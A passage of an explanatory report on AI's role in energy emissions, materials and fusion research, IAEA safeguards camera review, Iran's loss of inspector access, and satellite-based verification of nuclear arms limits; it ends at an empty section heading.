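In 2019 ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's cloud and data tools could help it raise production in the Permian Basin, in the southern United States, by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra oil would emit nearly 8 million tonnes a year. The production figure was a company forecast for investors, not a measured effect of AI.

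Some of the extra oil would replace oil from other producers, so total emissions would rise by less. How much they rise depends on how far AI lowers the oil price, which the IEA has not estimated. As an illustration, it calculates that if crude oil became $10 a barrel cheaper, the extra fuel people burned would emit as much as 20 million cars. Even if AI raised world oil consumption by only 1%, or about a million barrels a day, the extra emissions of nearly 160 Mt a year would almost cancel the 170 Mt net saving in the table.

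The totals already include some of the emissions from new gas plants for data centres, because the IEA counts emissions from the electricity that data centres use. Its 2025 report projected that annual gas demand for this purpose would be 35 billion cubic metres higher in 2035 than in 2024, or 55 billion higher with rapid growth. The carbon dioxide figures omit any methane that leaks before the gas reaches the plant. If 1.5% of the 35 billion cubic metres leaked, the methane would warm the climate over 20 years about as much as 30 Mt of carbon dioxide.

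Developers in the United States are planning gas plants at data centres because a connection to the grid can take years. Chevron and its partners have proposed 4 GW of such plants. ExxonMobil is considering a 1.5 GW plant and says it would capture over 90% of the carbon dioxide. In its 2026 update, the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, but only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* says all these turbines are for data centres, but the IEA does not.

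A total for 2035 also leaves out what these plants emit afterwards. At 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 20 GW of gas plants running at 60% of capacity would release about 42 Mt a year. Over 30 years they would release about 1,260 Mt, nearly as much as the IEA's entire potential saving for 2035. The owners could run the plants less once the grid connection is in place, but they will already have paid for the turbines and will need an incentive to cut back.

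### New materials and fusion

A cheap new battery or solar material could save more emissions than any of the efficiency tools, and neither large estimate fully counts that possibility. Many candidate materials have yet to be explored. For example, laboratories have made less than 0.01% of possible perovskites, a family of crystals that may make solar panels cheaper, according to the IEA.

AI speeds up the search by predicting the energy of a crystal from the arrangement of its atoms. If the predicted energy is lower than that of every combination of known compounds with the same ingredients, the crystal should be stable. But the calculation usually applies at absolute zero, and it does not show that anyone can make the crystal or that it would be useful in a battery.

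Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 stable ones. Stern and colleagues cite GNoME as a possible source of energy breakthroughs. In a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many closely resembled known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements.

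Researchers have also disputed claims to have made the predicted materials. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and most of the reported compounds were probably disordered forms of known ones.

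In a widely reported 2024 economic study, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI. In May 2025 the university said it had no confidence in the data or the results.

There is better evidence that AI can shorten a list of candidates. In 2024 researchers from Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that they had narrowed 32 million possible battery materials to 18 within days. They then made and tested one, a solid electrolyte that replaces part of the lithium with sodium. It worked in the laboratory, but a commercial battery must also survive thousands of charges and be cheap to manufacture.

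These later stages take most of the time. The IEA finds that energy technologies such as lithium-ion batteries and solar panels took more than 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach a mass market. Even if AI halved the time from invention to first sale, a material invented in 2026 would go on sale around 2041.

In fusion, AI helps keep the fuel stable. A tokamak, the most common kind of experimental fusion reactor, uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms break apart. Disturbances can tear the magnetic field and end the reaction within a fraction of a second. Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues trained a neural network on past experiments to predict these tears up to 300 milliseconds ahead. In *Nature* in 2024, they reported that a controller using the predictions had adjusted the heating and shape of the plasma in time to avoid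 tears at DIII-D, an American tokamak. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. A power station would need this kind of control, as well as walls that withstand years of radiation and a way to breed its own fuel.

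## How does AI help inspectors watch civilian nuclear sites?

Nuclear power stations generate electricity with very little carbon dioxide, but the same industry handles material that a state could use in weapons. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise this share to about 5% for most power stations or about 90% for a bomb. Inspectors use measures called safeguards to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards do not include counting weapons under arms treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna unconnected to the IEA, applies safeguards worldwide, and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, also applies them within the EU. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening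 the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### What the cameras record

Inspectors visit most sites only occasionally. Between visits, cameras and seals that reveal tampering keep an unbroken record of what happens to the nuclear material, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 cameras in 2021, according to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*.

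Many of these cameras overlook the ponds where power stations cool their used fuel. After some years, workers load the fuel into a cask, a heavy shielded container, and take it to a dry store. A full cask can hold enough plutonium for more than one weapon, though a state would first have to chemically separate it from the used fuel. An inspector reviewing the footage checks that each cask reached the store and that the operator declared the transfer.

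*Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018) reports that inspectors consider these transfers among the slowest things to review. A single transfer can last one to two weeks, and the inspector must follow the cask from camera to camera while people, cranes and other containers move through the picture. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports that a month of footage from some sites takes several working days to review. Delay matters because the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium in used fuel within three months, and of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month.

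Inspectors have long used software that detects changes between pictures. They draw an area of interest, such as the gate of a pond, and the program compares each picture with the one before. In its simplest form, it calculates

*c* = (1/*n*) Σ |*I*<sub>t</sub>(*i*) − *I*<sub>t−1</sub>(*i*)|,

where *n* is the number of pixels in the area and *I*<sub>t</sub>(*i*) is the brightness of pixel *i* at time *t*. The program raises an alarm if *c* exceeds a threshold. A passing cask raises *c*, but so does a worker in bright overalls, the shadow of a crane or a lamp that someone switches on. If the inspector sets the threshold high enough to ignore workers, the program may also ignore a small, dark container.

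A camera that takes a picture every five minutes takes about 52,000 in six months. Even if only 1% raised a false alarm, the inspector would have more than 500 to dismiss. Images from enrichment plants are even harder to review, because people work in some areas day and night. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), cameras there can produce thousands of files for review each month, whether a timer or movement triggers the cameras.

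### Recognising a cask

A neural network can detect a particular object instead of any change. Cui and colleagues began with a network that other researchers had trained on everyday objects, because it could already recognise edges and simple shapes. They retrained it with pictures of drums and other containers at two American laboratories, where they imitated the handling of nuclear waste and fuel.

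The IAEA and the same laboratories then used real surveillance footage. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues labelled 2,384 images of fuel casks from 23 cameras at five nuclear facilities. They trained a network on about 1,900 of them and tested it on 475 others, where it reached a mean average precision of 92.9%.

This measure combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real. Both depend on the alarm threshold, so average precision is the mean of the precision *P* over all detection rates *r*,

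AP = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *P*(*r*) d*r*,

and the mean is taken over the kinds of object. A score of 92.9% therefore does not mean that the network found 92.9% of the casks. The team also chose the test images at random, so most of them probably came from the same cameras as the training images. The score is weak evidence of how the network would perform at a sixth facility.

The software also has to follow casks as well as find them in pictures, since a cask may stand in the same place for weeks. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, trained neural networks to follow casks from the spent fuel pond to the dry store at CANDU power stations, which use a Canadian reactor design. Servers analyse the pictures automatically, so inspectors don't have to wait for the program to run. The review software then marks the likely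 transfers and fills in a draft report, which inspectors check against the footage.

Thomas, Pollack and colleagues report that this system was far more accurate than motion detection in tests. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. These are a small share of the sites the agency watches, and extending the method is difficult because buildings and casks vary.

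### A separate model for each camera

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has developed a tool that avoids the need for one network that works everywhere. With its Next Generation Model Trainer, inspectors train a separate model for each camera and area of interest. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, combine a large vision network, already trained on other images, with a small classifier that answers one yes-or-no question. Training such a model works broadly as follows:

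1. An inspector chooses an area and a question, such as whether a cask is passing through the pond gate.
2. The large network turns each picture of that area into a list of numbers that describe its shapes and textures.
3. The inspector labels a few pictures "yes" or "no", and the classifier learns which numbers distinguish them.
4. The program selects further pictures whose labels would improve the classifier most, and the inspector labels those. This is called active learning.
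5. The program copies labels to pictures that closely resemble the labelled ones, which is called label propagation.
6. Inspectors test the model before they rely on it.

A common classifier of this kind calculates the probability of "yes" as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*z* + *b*)</sup>),

where *z* is the list of numbers from the large network, and training sets *w* and *b*. A picture with *p* = 0.51 is usually more worth labelling than one with *p* = 0.99, because the classifier is still unsure about it.

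Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* that inspectors cannot send their footage to an outside company for labelling because it is too sensitive, but that they can realistically label a few well-chosen pictures themselves. A fixed camera also helps, since next month's pictures will mostly resemble last month's. But inspectors may have to retrain the model if someone moves the camera or the operator buys a different type of cask.

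### How many events does the software miss?

The tool reduced the number of events inspectors had to review from 700 to 11 in a six-month period, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). Euratom is now introducing it at nuclear sites across the EU. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues validated the tool at the inspectorates, so its future users have tried it. However, the test was not independent, because staff from both Euratom and the IAEA co-wrote the paper.

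The Joint Research Centre claims that the software still spots "everything that matters". Its announcement does not give a detection rate or explain how anyone checked for missed events. It also leaves out how many cameras the figures cover and how many of the 11 events were real. The fall from 700 to 11 shows that inspectors have less to review, but not that the software picked the right events.

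To count the misses, inspectors could review the whole six months by hand. Suppose they found that all 11 events were real and that the software had missed none. If the true detection rate is *d* and the events are independent, the chance of catching all 11 is *d*<sup>11</sup>. For *d* = 0.76 this is about 5%, so even a perfect result could not firmly rule out a model that misses almost a quarter of events. To show with the same confidence that the detection rate exceeds 99%, inspectors would need 299 real events, all of them caught. They could collect that many by combining cameras, but each camera has its own model, and the average detection rate could be high even if one model missed many events.

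Archives also contain few, if any, examples of fuel being diverted, which inspectors most need to catch. Inspectors can test the software on transfers that the operator declared, but a state diverting fuel might deliberately make the images unlike the training data by covering the cask, using an unfamiliar container or working at the edge of the picture. A model may also have learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as a mark on the floor where casks usually stand. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States found that vision models can do this, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial intelligence and its convergence with nuclear safety, security and safeguards*. Staged diversions with disguised containers would be a better test than more footage of ordinary transfers.

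Another approach is to train a network on normal activity and flag whatever departs from it, as Gastelum, Smith and Hamel (2019) proposed in *Detecting Anomalies in Safeguards Surveillance Data*. This might catch a container that no inspector had thought to label, but it would also flag a new forklift truck, which brings back some of the false alarms. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, tried tools that let people search surveillance images with written descriptions. Participants in a training exercise liked the idea, but this does not show how often the search finds the right picture.

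Missing a diversion is much worse than checking a harmless event, and the software should reflect this. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, notes that surveillance models need to penalise misses. If a miss is *k* times as costly as a false alarm, the software should flag an event whenever its probability exceeds

1 / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 99, it should flag anything with at least a 1% chance of being real. Inspectors would then have more to review, so it should not be designed to cut their workload as much as possible.

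### Open sources and used fuel

The IAEA also searches news, trade data and other public sources for signs of nuclear activity that a state has not declared. Machine learning helps collect this material and rank it by relevance, and analysts then validate the top items. They may never see an item that the software ranks too low, so here too evidence can be missed without anyone noticing.

Other tools check the used fuel. In a pond, its radiation drives electrons through the water faster than light travels in water, which produces a blue glow called Cherenkov light. A dummy put in place of the fuel glows differently. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised a partly autonomous floating robot that photographs this glow, so that staff spend less time near the radiation.

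Used fuel also emits gamma rays. Detectors can measure them from many angles around a fuel assembly, a bundle of thin rods called pins, and a computer then reconstructs a cross-section much as a hospital scanner does. A missing pin shows up as a gap in the image. *Quantitative Imaging and Automated Fuel Pin Identification for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) describes a program that finds these gaps automatically, though it depends heavily on image quality.

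Developers can simulate the radiation from intact and incomplete fuel assemblies, which gives them far more training examples than real diversions could. But the working group that Sokolov summarised found that AI sometimes matched traditional instruments on used fuel but was not accurate enough to make decisions by itself.

### Who draws the conclusion

In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to a workshop in Vienna on AI in safeguards. Participants concluded that small models built for one task are often more reliable, more efficient and easier to understand than general-purpose systems (IAEA, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, 2025). The cask trackers and single-camera classifiers are models of this kind. Large language models sometimes invent plausible answers, which participants considered unavoidable for now. The IAEA's safeguards department runs a chatbot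 on its own offline computers, but mainly for administrative work.

The workshop report also states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". A safeguards conclusion is the IAEA's judgement about a whole state, for example that all its declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The department plans to use the workshop's findings in its internal AI policies, but the statement is not a formal ban.

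There are good reasons to keep this judgement with people. Inspectors must weigh footage against the state's accounts, laboratory samples, satellite images and their own visits. A government accused of cheating will also demand reasons, and a probability from a neural network does little to justify the accusation.

When footage shows an unexplained event, the IAEA normally asks the state for clarification first, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). It can then request more information or repeat its measurements, sometimes while the operator stops a production line so that inspectors can recount the material. It can also ask for more access than it usually has. All of these steps depend on the state's cooperation.

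### Losing access in Iran

Cameras can help inspectors keep some knowledge of a site they cannot reach. In Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' visits, the IAEA has relied on surveillance and remote data collection to keep track of nuclear material. This kind of monitoring works only if the government lets the equipment stay in place and transmit data from the site.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran's president enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July, and Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول* also dates the bar on inspectors to July. An article republished by Georgia Tech gives an earlier date, saying Iran announced on 28 June that it had ended cooperation. The article adds that Iran removed cameras and other monitoring devices from the halls where centrifuges enrich uranium,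 but many cameras had gone years earlier. In June 2022 the IAEA announced that Iran was removing 27 cameras it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear agreement.

Inspectors still have some access, and they visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026. But they have not entered the bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan for more than sixteen months, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes.

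The IAEA's main concern is Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could supply up to ten weapons if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that this figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025. The IAEA does not know how much of the uranium remains or where it is. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the attacks began.

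Better software cannot fill this gap, because no camera recorded footage for it to review. Satellite images can show whether a damaged building is under repair, but they cannot be used to measure uranium in a tunnel. In October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his agency had identified no such repairs since June 2025.

In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's statement is not evidence that Iran has diverted any, and Iran denies seeking a bomb. The IAEA's board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's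 conditions are met and the war has definitively ended. He suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to inspect the sites to see how well American weapons had worked.

Even if inspectors return, they may not be able to work out what happened while they were away. If they found 400 kilograms of the uranium, they would have to determine whether the other 41 were under rubble or someone had taken them.

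## Can satellites and image recognition replace inspectors in counting nuclear weapons?

Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers well enough to reveal a large build-up, and image recognition helps analysts search the pictures. But satellite images can't show how many warheads are inside a closed missile. American and Russian inspectors could check this at each other's bases until 2020. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes a partial substitute, in which each country would open its silos and uncover some of its missiles while the other's satellites pass overhead.

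### What inspectors did under New START

Twice a year, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers. Every item had a unique identifier, and each country notified the other when one moved or changed status. Inspectors then checked samples from the lists. Each side could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight more to other places, such as repair facilities and former missile sites. An inspection to count warheads went broadly as follows:

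1. The inspectors named the base they wanted to see, and the host had one hour to lock it down.
2. They chose one deployed missile.
3. The host gave them a view of the missile's front section, either in the launcher or in a nearby storage building.
4. A cover hid the design of the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.
5. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the total with the number declared for that missile.
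6. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, they could check it with a radiation detector.

This procedure had gaps. According to Morić and Korda, an hour was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers off the base. Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on American Trident missiles might conceal extra warheads. Neither side could enter the other's warhead stores.

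The inspectors also saw few missiles. Suppose that 20 of a country's 400 missiles secretly carry extra warheads. Ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would find at least one of the 20 with a probability of

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 0.40.

The inspections still discouraged cheating, because a country could not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

### How satellites verified SALT II

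Earlier agreements relied on national technical means, meaning a state's own satellites and other sensors. In 1972 Richard Helms, the head of American intelligence, called photographic satellites the primary means of verifying the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, according to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. The analyst Michael Krepon notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I, both from that year, were the first arms control agreements to protect such satellites.

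The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, because Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, but both countries observed its provisions until 1986. They used satellites to look for new silos and submarines, and radio receivers to pick up signals from missile tests. They also agreed not to hide their weapons in ways that would impede this monitoring.

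SALT II limited launchers, with a special limit for those whose missiles carried several warheads. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher of that type counted towards the special limit, whatever its missile actually carried, so nobody had to look inside a missile. New START instead counted the warheads on each missile, so a country that loaded fewer than the maximum had fewer counted. Only inspectors could confirm the lower number.

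### Showing weapons to satellites

Morić and Korda want to restore New START's limits, data exchanges and notifications, but without inspectors. The United States and Russia would also have to renew their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. That promise lapsed with the treaty, according to *A New Era*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The two countries would then take agreed steps to make their weapons easier to observe remotely, which Morić and Korda call cooperative technical means.

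| Weapon | What the host would do | What a satellite could check |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | Open the door during a chosen pass | Whether the silo is loaded |
| Missile on a submarine | Open the hatches in port | How many tubes are loaded |
| Mobile launcher | Display it at its base with a painted code or simple marking | How many launchers are at the base |
| Bomber | Paint a code on the wings or fuselage | Which aircraft is at which base |
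| Warheads on a missile | Uncover the reentry vehicles | The largest number it could be carrying |

The other country would choose the launcher and the time, and the host would learn of the choice too late to rearrange its weapons.

These checks need very sharp images. Göttsche and Glaser (2021) say in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* that satellite images are already so detailed that further improvement is no longer critical. That is reasonable for counting silos or aircraft, but not for looking inside a launcher. Morić and Korda show a commercial image, with 30-centimetre pixels, of a submarine with open hatches. The five visible bumps could be either missiles in their canisters or seals that keep out water.

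Government satellites take sharper images than commercial ones. In 2019 President Trump published a classified photograph of the aftermath of a failed Iranian launch, and outside analysts used it to work out that American spy satellites can resolve about 10 centimetres. A typical American reentry vehicle is roughly half a metre wide at its base, so it would span about five pixels in such an image and fewer than two in the commercial image. A country could probably count reentry vehicles with its own best satellites, but it might be unwilling to publish the pictures as proof of a violation.

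Countries could avoid uncovering missiles by assigning each type a fixed number of warheads. New START did this for bombers, counting each as one warhead. But the right number is hard to choose. Suppose a country has 400 missiles that can each carry three warheads but now carry one. If the rule assigns three, 1,200 warheads count toward the country's limit when it has only 400. If the rule assigns one, the country could add 800 warheads without any of them counting toward the limit.

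### Twelve hours to load a silo

Loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, according to an estimate published by Sandia National Laboratories in 2000. The crew needs a crane, transport vehicles and guards. Morić and Korda note that support vehicles are recognisable in images with a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, and many commercial satellites take sharper images than that.

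Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew could start loading just after one pass and finish before the next. This can be ruled out only if the longest gap between usable images is shorter than the loading time. Korda (2026) reports in *Eyes in the Sky* that some commercial fleets can now photograph the entire globe every day at a resolution of 50 centimetres. Daily images could still miss a loading operation that takes 12 hours, but an image every six hours would capture it at least twice.

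Cloud can make both of those images useless. If it spoiled half of all images at random, it would spoil both a quarter of the time. The true figure would be higher, because morning cloud often lasts into the afternoon. Synthetic aperture radar works through cloud and at night. The satellite sends out radio pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into a detailed image.

In a field exercise in March 2023, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) staged an inspection to confirm that a military site held no nuclear weapons. *Use of Satellite Imagery in Support of On-Site Inspections* (Shin, Bedenko and Podvig) describes how a partner organisation tried to watch the site from space during the lockdown, the hours between the inspectors' choice of site and their arrival. Only two of the six companies it approached could offer suitable times. Cloud ruined every high-resolution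 optical image taken before and during the inspection, and the sky cleared a day too late.

Radar produced two images during the lockdown, at 14:12 and 20:56. In the second, software detected what may have been a vehicle driving on an exit ramp during the ten-second recording. Images less than seven hours apart would have caught the loading of an SS-18 missile, but a lorry can carry a warhead out of a base in minutes.

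Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites pass often enough to detect missile loading. The exercise is a useful caution because a satellite can pass over a site without capturing an image. It was also a harder test than a government would face, since governments have their own satellites and don't have to compete with a company's other customers.

### Finding and identifying bombers

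Bombers are the most promising case for image recognition. They are large and often stand in the open, and if each counts as one warhead, nobody has to look inside. Monitoring an air base would combine two kinds of satellite:

1. A radar satellite records the base in any weather.
2. A program finds each aircraft, separates bombers from transport planes and helicopters, and counts them. It also compares the image with earlier ones to see which aircraft have moved.
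3. When the sky clears, an optical satellite takes a sharper picture of the bombers that the program found.
4. An analyst reads the painted codes and looks them up in a database shared by the two countries, which lists each bomber's type and home base.
5. If a bomber is missing or in the wrong place, the analyst checks whether its owner has sent a notification. New START required one when a bomber spent more than 24 hours at an undeclared base. If there is none, the government asks for an explanation.

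The codes would have to be large, because a letter must be about seven pixels high to be legible, or 2.1 metres in an image with 30-centimetre pixels. Without codes, analysts must rely on small differences in shape. For example, American B-52 bombers that can carry nuclear weapons have a fin on each side of the fuselage that other B-52s lack, but each fin is only about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel.

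Morić and Korda demonstrate the first two steps with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, taken in 2020. A program marks the aircraft and helicopters and sorts them by type. Morić and Korda do not give the program's detection rate or false alarm rate, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how often it fails.

### How the program learns to recognise a bomber

Developers train a recognition program on images in which people have drawn a box around each aircraft and named its type. A program trained on ordinary photographs needs new examples for radar, because the same aircraft looks very different in radar images. Engines and sharp edges return strong echoes, while smooth surfaces may almost disappear. The pattern of echoes also changes with the aircraft's angle to the satellite, so the program needs examples from many angles.

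Few training examples exist for rare weapons. Russia has fewer than two dozen Tu-160 bombers, and they usually stand at a handful of bases. A thousand pictures of them would mostly show the same aircraft on the same concrete, so a network trained on them might learn to recognise the concrete instead of the aircraft.

Something similar happened with MSTAR, an American collection of radar images that researchers have long used to test programs that recognize military vehicles. In 2016 Sizhe Chen and colleagues reported 99% accuracy on its ten vehicle types. But the images of each type came largely from one patch of ground, and Schumacher and Schiller had already shown in 2005 that a program could often identify the vehicle from the surrounding ground alone.

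Simulated images can make up for some of the shortage. In 2020, Jacob Shermeyer and colleagues' RarePlanes project combined satellite images of 112 places, containing about 14,700 labelled aircraft, with 50,000 artificial images containing about 630,000 more. A detector trained on the artificial images and a small share of the real ones did nearly as well as one trained on all the real ones. Simulated images can show a bomber in snow or at a base it has never visited, but their accuracy is limited by how well the developers know what the aircraft looks like to the sensor.

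Image recognition is usually less accurate at unfamiliar sites. In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested a network that sorted satellite images into 62 categories, including airports and military facilities. It was right about 60% of the time on new images from the same years as its training data and 53% of the time on images from later years. Its accuracy on the later images was lowest in Africa, at 32%. Newer networks would probably score higher, and recognising a bomber is a different task. A treaty negotiator would need to know how accurately a network recognises nuclear bombers at bases outside its training data, but no such figure appears to have been published.

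Even an imperfect program can save analysts time. In 2017 Richard Marcum, Curt Davis and colleagues used a neural network to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. Analysts who checked only the places it flagged found about 90% of the sites in 42 minutes, about as many as a purely visual search would find in 60 hours. Those sites are easier to find than mobile missile launchers because they have a distinctive layout and stay in one place.

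### Five violations in 10,000 images

Suppose that a monitoring agency collects 10,000 images in a year and that 5 show a real violation, such as an undeclared missile loading. Its program has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The expected numbers of true and false alarms are

5 × 0.95 = 4.75 and 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95.

About 5 alarms are real and 100 are false, so an analyst who checks an alarm has less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding a violation.

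A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same two rates, and the agency keeps only the images that both sensors flag, the expected numbers become

4.75 × 0.95 ≈ 4.5 and 99.95 × 0.01 ≈ 1.

More than four in five of the remaining alarms are now real, and the agency has lost only a quarter of one violation on average. In general, if *p* is the share of images that show a violation, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the odds that an alarm from *n* sensors is real are

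*p*/(1 − *p*) × (*d*/*f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With these rates, each extra sensor multiplies the odds by 95.

The formula holds only if the sensors make their mistakes independently, which they often don't. When a crew repairs a silo, it may bring the same crane that it would use to load a missile. A radar image and a photograph will both show the crane, and both programs may wrongly report a loading. A decoy with the right shape and a metal coating could also fool both sensors. Suppose that 30 of the 100 false alarms have causes of this kind. The second sensor then leaves

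30 + 70 × 0.01 = 30.7

false alarms instead of one. Only about 1 in 8 of the remaining alarms is real.

Weather can make both sensors miss the same violation. Two optical satellites cannot see through the same cloud, and wet snow can cover a painted code while also changing the radar echo from an aircraft. Even if the first sensor is a radar that works in all weathers, a second, optical sensor that is blind 60% of the time would confirm only

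4.75 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 1.8

of the five violations. An agency that ignored every alarm without a second sensor's support would therefore miss most of the cheating.

It would be safer to use the second sensor to decide which alarms analysts examine first, without dismissing the rest. Analysts can then check the alarms against evidence whose errors have different causes, such as radio signals or the host's own notifications. Morić and Korda also recommend looking for patterns over time. One crane at a silo proves little, but a missile field with five times as much reported maintenance as its neighbours would justify a question. Analysts can manage a hundred false alarms a year, but a government that made public accusations based on even a few of them would soon lose credibility.

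### Warheads that satellites cannot count

Satellite images can show how many reentry vehicles are exposed, but not whether they contain nuclear warheads or are decoys. Confirming a warhead requires instruments close to it, and doing so without revealing its design is a separate problem. Morić and Korda would therefore treat the number of visible reentry vehicles as an upper limit. If a missile has four, it carries at most four warheads, and the host gains little by presenting a decoy as a warhead. But the count is valid only when the satellite passes over, and the host could add more later.

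Remote checks could partly make up for this by being more frequent, since nobody has to travel. With 50 random checks a year instead of 10, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 overloaded missiles among 400 would rise from 40% to 92%. The host would still have to uncover a missile for each check, so military commanders might resist doing that many.

Stored warheads are even harder to count. Russia has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 warheads for shorter-range, or non-strategic, weapons, and the United States has about 200. New START did not limit these warheads. Russia says it keeps its own in central stores, away from their launchers, but many regional stores are close to the units that would use them.

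Satellites cannot see into these stores, but they may show whether anything has left. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, its position in the wave's cycle, as well as its strength. Analysts compare two images taken from nearly the same orbit by calculating their coherence,

γ = |Σ *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>*| / √(Σ|*s*<sub>1</sub>|² Σ|*s*<sub>2</sub>|²),

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the echoes from the same small patch of ground on the two dates, written as complex numbers, and the asterisk stands for the complex conjugate. A value near 1 means that the patch has hardly changed. A heavy vehicle that disturbs the surface lowers the value, so its tracks appear as dark lines. Software can search for such lines, although rain, wind and growing plants also lower coherence.

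Morić and Korda suggest that the host could make movements easier to detect by covering the access roads with compacted sand, laying metal chains across them or placing radar reflectors beside them. If the radar has a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, moving a reflector one millimetre further from the satellite shifts the phase of the returning signal by 23 degrees. Concrete blocks in front of the doors would force a crew to bring in heavy equipment, making any movement slower and easier to see. None of these measures would show how many warheads are in the store, and Morić and Korda accept that a country could still move a few unnoticed.

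Their reply is that cheating on a scale that matters would be visible. Suppose that a country wanted to add two warheads to each of 200 missiles. If each operation had only a 2% chance of attracting an analyst's attention, the chance that all 200 would go unnoticed is

0.98<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.02.

Morić and Korda also point to the State Department's 2024 compliance report. Even without inspections, the department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above New START's limits, though it did not rule out a small excess of warheads.

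The discovery of China's new silos supports the same argument. In 2021 Korda and other researchers outside government found fields with room for 320 silos. Inflatable domes covered the construction sites, but they were so distinctive that they helped the search. The search began when Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen noticed a clue in a Chinese state television video, so human expertise mattered at least as much as software. But counting silos did not tell the researchers how many held missiles or how many warheads each missile carried.

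Large-scale cheating with launchers is therefore very hard to hide. Extra warheads are easier to hide, because adding them to existing missiles requires no new construction and can look like maintenance. Morić and Korda go too far when they write that satellites could offer "the same degree of mutual transparency" as New START if every country cooperated, because nobody has tested the full procedure and it has no equivalent of the inspectors' radiation detector.

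### How governments have responded

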